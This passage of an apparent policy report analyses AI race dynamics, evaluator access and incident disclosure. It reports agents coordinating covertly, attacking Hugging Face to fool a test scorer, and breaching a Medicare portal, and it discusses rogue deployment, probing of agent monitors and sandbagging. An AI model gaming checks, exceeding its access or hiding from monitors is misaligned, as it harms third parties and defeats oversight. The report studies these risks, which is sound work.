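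METR has conflicts of interest even without payment. Anthropic offered a member of METR's team a job during talks about a possible role. The evaluator declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticizes a company's redactions. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But those supervisors work for authorities that can demand documents and punish a bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave.

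Relying on several evaluators would make it harder for a company to replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

### Who takes part

A company may be at a disadvantage if it alone admits outside evaluators. Altman supported the idea of embedded evaluators in September 2026, but OpenAI had announced no plan for them by October 19. It has allowed narrower inspections. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent three weeks looking for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

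In the widest of these exercises, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). This finding is evidence about danger as well as capability, but an agent that can hide briefly on a company's computers may still be far from causing a catastrophe.

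No Chinese developer or institute took part in any of these exercises. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. China was not a founding member of the government network.

The United States and China have each tested the other's models without needing permission, because Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models and American companies sell access to theirs. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of both Chinese and American models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than leading American ones, and that agents built on them were far more likely to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. These tests covered only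 released models, so neither country can tell from them what the other is training now. A government is also unlikely to accept a rival's test as neutral.

### When openness makes a race worse

Rivals who learn how capable each other's models are may take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues found this in a mathematical model where the team with the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that the result depends on how much a small lead matters.

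Their model keeps the capabilities, safety levels and payoffs of the earlier race, but has only two developers and adds luck. A developer's performance is again its capability minus its safety level, and A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (A's performance − B's performance)))

Here *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If A's performance is 0.4 higher, A has a 69% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 88% when it is 5 and almost 100% when it is 20.

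Suppose the two are equally capable and know it. If one cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *m* × *d*/4. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, each stops cutting corners when that gain no longer outweighs the extra chance of disaster. With enmity *e*, this happens at a safety level of

*s* = 2 / (*m* × *e*)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the same formulas, when enmity is 0.9 and both developers know the gap in their capabilities.

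| Gap in capability | Lead matters little (*m* = 2) | Lead matters more (*m* = 5) | Lead nearly decides the race (*m* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 46% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 22% | 24% |

When a lead matters a lot, equal rivals cut back on safety because a little recklessness can decide the race. A developer that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful, and its careless rival probably won't win. When luck matters most, equal rivals take every precaution, and any danger comes from a weaker developer taking risks to catch up.

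Publishing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. To find the overall effect, Emery and colleagues compared races in which everyone knows both capabilities with races in which each developer knows only its own. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness was safer when *m*, which sets how decisive a performance lead is, was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above that. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.25 gives an 82% chance of winning.

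In both kinds of race, the risk is at least as high as when the developers do not know even their own capabilities. The risk rises if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, partly because each developer then relies on the other's precautions.

Here too, the developers choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to each other as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. Real developers could. A monthly ranking of unreleased models might expose a broken promise within weeks, but it might also tempt two companies to cut corners on safety by showing them that they are nearly tied.

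An inspector could reduce this conflict by reporting only whether each developer's model is below the agreed line. In the example with scores of 94 and 96, the inspector would announce that both models are below 100, and neither developer would learn that it was two points ahead or behind. This works less well if the line is just above the best models, because passing the test then reveals almost as much as the score. The arrangement also requires both sides to trust the inspector.

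Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make it hard to share the details privately. Publishing how a company monitors its agents would help rivals copy good practice without revealing how capable its next model is.

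### Narrowing the range enough

Suppose there are two AI developers, and each gains 3 from an improvement if the other holds back but would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If the danger threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next ten improvements, the next one has an expected loss of 2, so the developer continues. If evaluations narrowed the range to the next seven improvements, the expected loss would rise to about 2.9, and the developer would still continue. If they narrowed it to the next six, the expected loss would be about 3.3, and each developer would want to stop as long as the other did.

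Years of good research could therefore have no effect on cooperation until one more study made a large difference. In the climate experiments, this change occurred between threshold ranges 20 and 10 chips wide.

Evaluations can also show that some steps are safe. If tests rule out a catastrophe at the next four improvements, developers can make those four, and the remaining range of possible danger thresholds is then narrow enough that they would stop. But a mistaken test result would be dangerous, because both developers would go ahead with confidence.

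Some tests bear on the danger threshold much more directly than others. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, written by an industry group, describes three common kinds:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can help with a step that stops most attackers, such as laboratory work.
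- A threat simulation has people attempt a long, harmless imitation of an attack, with and without the model.

A relative assessment takes little effort, but once a model is stronger than every model known to be safe, it can't show how much stronger a model can get before it becomes dangerous. A threat simulation gives a better idea of this for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because experts can describe most of the steps an attacker would have to take. There is no agreed list of steps for loss of control. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence before they try to audit anyone.

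Shared evidence could help even if the range of possible danger thresholds stays wide. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worried state races if it knows its rival sees little danger. A test that both sides helped design might persuade the skeptic, or at least show the worried side that its rival has seen the same alarming result. Whether either side would then hold back depends on how much it thinks it would lose.

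### What a common test would need

A shared test must include tasks that the best models cannot do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR then had, which the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability. Models also increasingly get perfect scores on Anthropic's own tests. A limit of 100 is useless if the test stops distinguishing models at 90, so testers would need to keep adding harder problems while retaining enough old ones to compare scores over time.

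Testers must also try equally hard. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will report 10%. One who allows ten will report

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If a limit were set at a score of 50%, one tester could approve a model and another reject it because they allowed it different numbers of attempts. Better tools, longer reasoning and extra training can change the score just as much. A developer subject to the limit would want a low score and would have no reason to draw out its model's full ability. A shared protocol would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the compute, and have an independent tester run the evaluation.

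The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting methods for every model, repeating tests with varied wording, comparing models at similar stages of development, and checking that the questions were not in the training data. Testers should also find out whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance. Models that recognize a test may behave differently during it, so some evidence should come from ordinary use.

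Commenting on Anthropic's arrangement with METR, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If only METR can carry out an assessment, and only at Anthropic, nobody can use it to compare Anthropic with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

Evaluators must run the test before models are released, so they will hold secrets that are valuable to rivals and hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers took no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses. An organization that tested unreleased models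 from both American and Chinese companies would be a much bigger target. Evaluators could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers and taking away only the results.

Trade secrets would remain a problem because the evidence a rival most wants to see may also help it most in catching up. Anthropic said it cut confidential information from METR's report because that information could speed up other developers. American and Chinese inspectors could run the same secret test side by side in each country and release only a joint verdict. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as passing and how soon to report a failure. Otherwise, a developer that failed could keep training while it challenged the test.

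## Early-warning signs and reported incidents

Developers can also learn about danger from incidents. A warning sign would help them cooperate if it appeared before anyone crossed the danger threshold, all of them saw and believed it, and they still had time to act. It would also have to narrow the range of possible thresholds enough that holding back was in each developer's own interest.

### Warnings in the climate game

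Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew from the start how wide the range of possible thresholds was. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when that range narrows partway through the game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play Dannenberg and colleagues' ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and faced the same 90% loss if the group fell short of the threshold.

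Thirty groups started knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of them unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132. The other ten got no warning. Ten more groups knew from the beginning that the threshold was $120.

| What the groups knew by round six | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
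|---|---|---|
| Threshold $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240, no warning | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156, after a warning | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132, after a warning | $124 | 61% |

Groups that received the precise warning gave significantly more in the second half than groups that received none. They also avoided the loss more often, but with only ten groups in each version, a difference of that size could be due to luck.

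The vaguer warning did not improve the groups' chances of success, partly because it also ruled out the lowest thresholds. A group that planned to give $100 had a 42% chance before the warning and a 22% chance after it.

Even the groups with the precise warning seldom gave enough to be safe. They aimed for about $120, the middle of the new range, which left an even chance of disaster. If each player gave $20, each would finish with $11 on average. If each gave $22, the group would reach $132 and everyone would keep $18 for certain, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. The middle of the range seems to have become a bad focal point. AI developers would make the same mistake if they set an agreed line at their best estimate of the danger threshold.

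### A warning that the danger is closer

A warning may also reveal that a threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 750 people who played online in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, each worth 50 pence. Groups in the warning versions were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. There were 25 groups in each version.

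| What the groups knew | Gave at least 100 tokens | Gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 throughout | 80% | – |
| 150 throughout | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

Both warnings raised contributions sharply, but most groups still fell short of 150 tokens, partly because too little time remained. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had given 50 by the halfway point had to give the maximum in every remaining round, and a group that had given less could no longer reach 150.

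The size of the required contribution also seems to have mattered, since more than a third of the groups that knew the threshold was 150 from the start failed too. Each player had to give 30 tokens to reach it and kept 10, compared with the 4 they would keep if nobody gave anything. With a threshold of 100, success would have left each player with 20, so a late warning can make cooperation less rewarding as well as more urgent.

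Players' pledges after the halfway point predicted their contributions much better than their first pledges did. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest requiring countries to make new commitments whenever a precise warning arrives, which would be sensible for AI developers too.

In both experiments, everyone received a true warning at the same time, expressed as a range of numbers. AI developers have instead had to rely on incidents as warnings.

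### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work alone and had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

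The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together, the agents achieved things that the investigators doubt any of them could have done alone.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information, though they wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Greenblatt (2026) adds that most of the activity came from an unreleased model and that, according to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Rivals and governments could not see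 those earlier signs for themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed the attack while it was happening.

Amodei treats the incident as a warning, although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents, willing to act the same way, could cause a catastrophe, and that capabilities are growing quickly. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he thinks every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

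If he is right, the warning came in time. But his estimate of 6 to 12 months is one executive's judgment, and its effect on other developers depends on whether they accept it. A developer who expects the danger to arrive within a particular six-month period sees a high risk in each of those months and may stop if others do. If the developer instead thinks it could arrive in any month of the next five years, the risk each month seems only a tenth as high, and the developer may well continue.

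### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the same month, but it was slower with some other incidents. In early September, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more websites.

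OpenAI explained that it had considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already published. It said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behavior and promised to write one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. By October 16 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. Most were from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

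In one of the June cases, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files (Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to Altman. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. Some of the delay may have been on the Australian side, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

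The breach seems to have done little direct harm, but the government didn't hear about it for three months, which is a long delay for a warning. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, models could handle tasks about two thirds longer by the end of that delay.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day but used the term AI. In both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments also promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting in or by November. ABC News' *China and the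 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel could be useful in an emergency. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. US officials could call quickly to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop the agents.

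It is less clear that the channel would help the two countries agree when to stop developing more capable models. The announcements do not specify what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one. Neither government can pass on a warning that its companies have withheld, and a call after an attack may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Two ways to read the same incident

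In published reports, OpenAI and Anthropic attributed much of their agents' misbehavior to small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and to tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. If this explanation is right, developers can fix the mistakes and carry on. Greenblatt's finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people is also mildly reassuring. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

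Suppose two developers each think there is a 20% chance that the danger threshold is near. One thinks an attack like this is three times as likely if the threshold is near than if it is far away. After the attack, its estimate rises to

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

The other developer thinks agents will behave this way whenever someone gives them impossible tasks and a route to the internet. It therefore considers the attack equally likely in both cases, and its estimate stays at 20%. Both developers reasoned correctly from the same event, but they now disagree about the danger, although they agreed before. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such disagreement can be enough to make even the worried developer race.

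Developers would need to publish how much work their agents do and how often their monitors catch planted misbehavior before anyone could conclude much from incident totals. If developers run ten times as many agents and report five times as many incidents, the reported rate per agent has halved. If they have also improved their monitoring, they may be reporting a larger share of what goes wrong.

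### Dangers that give no warning

Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to find a threshold is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to stop. People can also miss a warning. Bostrom fears that an AI might wait until it was strong enough to win, and such an AI would avoid giving any warning.

Seeing no warning is more reassuring when a nearby danger would probably have produced one. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the threshold is near, and that there are no false alarms. If a nearby danger would produce a visible sign half the time, seeing none lowers the chance to 11%. If it would produce one only a tenth of the time, seeing none lowers the chance only to about 18%. A year without incidents would therefore be decent evidence that clumsy agents were not about to cause a catastrophe, but only weak evidence about agents that can hide what they are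 doing.

### Getting companies to report

A company that reports an incident may lose customers and invite regulation, while its rivals learn from the mistake without those losses. If it would lose 2 units by reporting and 5 by being caught hiding the incident, it expects to do better by reporting only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 40%. The researchers who found the wiki posts probably raised that chance for everyone.

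Openness can also make a company look worse than its rivals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split mostly reflects what each company publishes, so using the list to rank the companies by safety would penalize Anthropic for its openness.

The law does not yet make up for these incentives. In Fortune (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that existing US transparency laws would not cover the events OpenAI disclosed. He wants lawmakers to expand these laws, because companies can stop voluntary reporting whenever they like.

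American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they promptly report the violation to a system run by NASA and it did not cause an accident. AI companies might report more near misses if they were offered similar terms. Companies have already shared two incidents with METR anonymously.

Incident reports need enough detail for outsiders to judge them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and records of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR also suggests publishing quick, narrow findings first, so that others do not have to wait for a full account.

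### Indicators fixed in advance

Developers are less likely to explain away a warning if they have agreed in advance what would count as one and how they would respond. The table gives some examples. Its figures are invented, and any figures developers agreed on would also be a matter of choice.

| Indicator | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a company's AI research led by AI | An outside evaluator puts it at 50% | Wait three months before using each new model for AI research |
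| How long agents break rules before staff notice | More than one day | Stop running large groups of agents until better monitoring passes a test |
| Share of planted misbehavior that monitors catch | Below 95% | Train no more capable model until the share recovers |

The trigger for unnoticed rule-breaking would probably have applied to OpenAI in July, because its agents used their message board for days. OpenAI would then have had to act whether or not it thought the attack showed that a catastrophe was near.

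The share of research led by AI could give earlier warning, but perhaps not much earlier. Anthropic estimated Claude's share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If it rose another 25 percentage points in six months, it would pass 50% in February 2027. Negotiators who began in August 2026 and took a year to agree on a trigger at 50% would finish about six months too late. To avoid the trigger, a company could also describe more of the work as led by people.

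Some laboratory evidence suggests that intermediate targets help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2011) in which groups had to reach one threshold halfway through a game and another at the end. Contributions rose toward the halfway point, fell sharply and then rose again, and the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold. However, the players knew where that threshold was. Hurlstone and colleagues also caution that people who expect a warning may become too optimistic while waiting for it. An AI developer might take each month without a warning as a reason to speed up.

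### Did the incidents change behavior?

The clearest change is in what companies disclose. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, promised reporting rules and published its list of cases, though outside researchers forced some of this disclosure by finding the wiki posts.

Some companies also made real sacrifices. OpenAI paid for extra monitoring and paused training in September after another agent escaped, while Anthropic gave METR access and postponed its next model. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down, which is fairly direct evidence that it influenced him. But he also cites the acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic might have done the same without the attack. Hurlstone and colleagues could test the effect of a warning by comparing groups that got one with groups that did not, but no such comparison is possible for the AI incidents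 of 2026.

Other evidence suggests the incidents did not slow development much. OpenAI published its system card for Astra less than two months after the attack, even though its own tests had shown that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior. In October, METR still found Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. Companies have announced delays lasting weeks, and each company chose its own delay. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to measure a shared limit but had not agreed on one.
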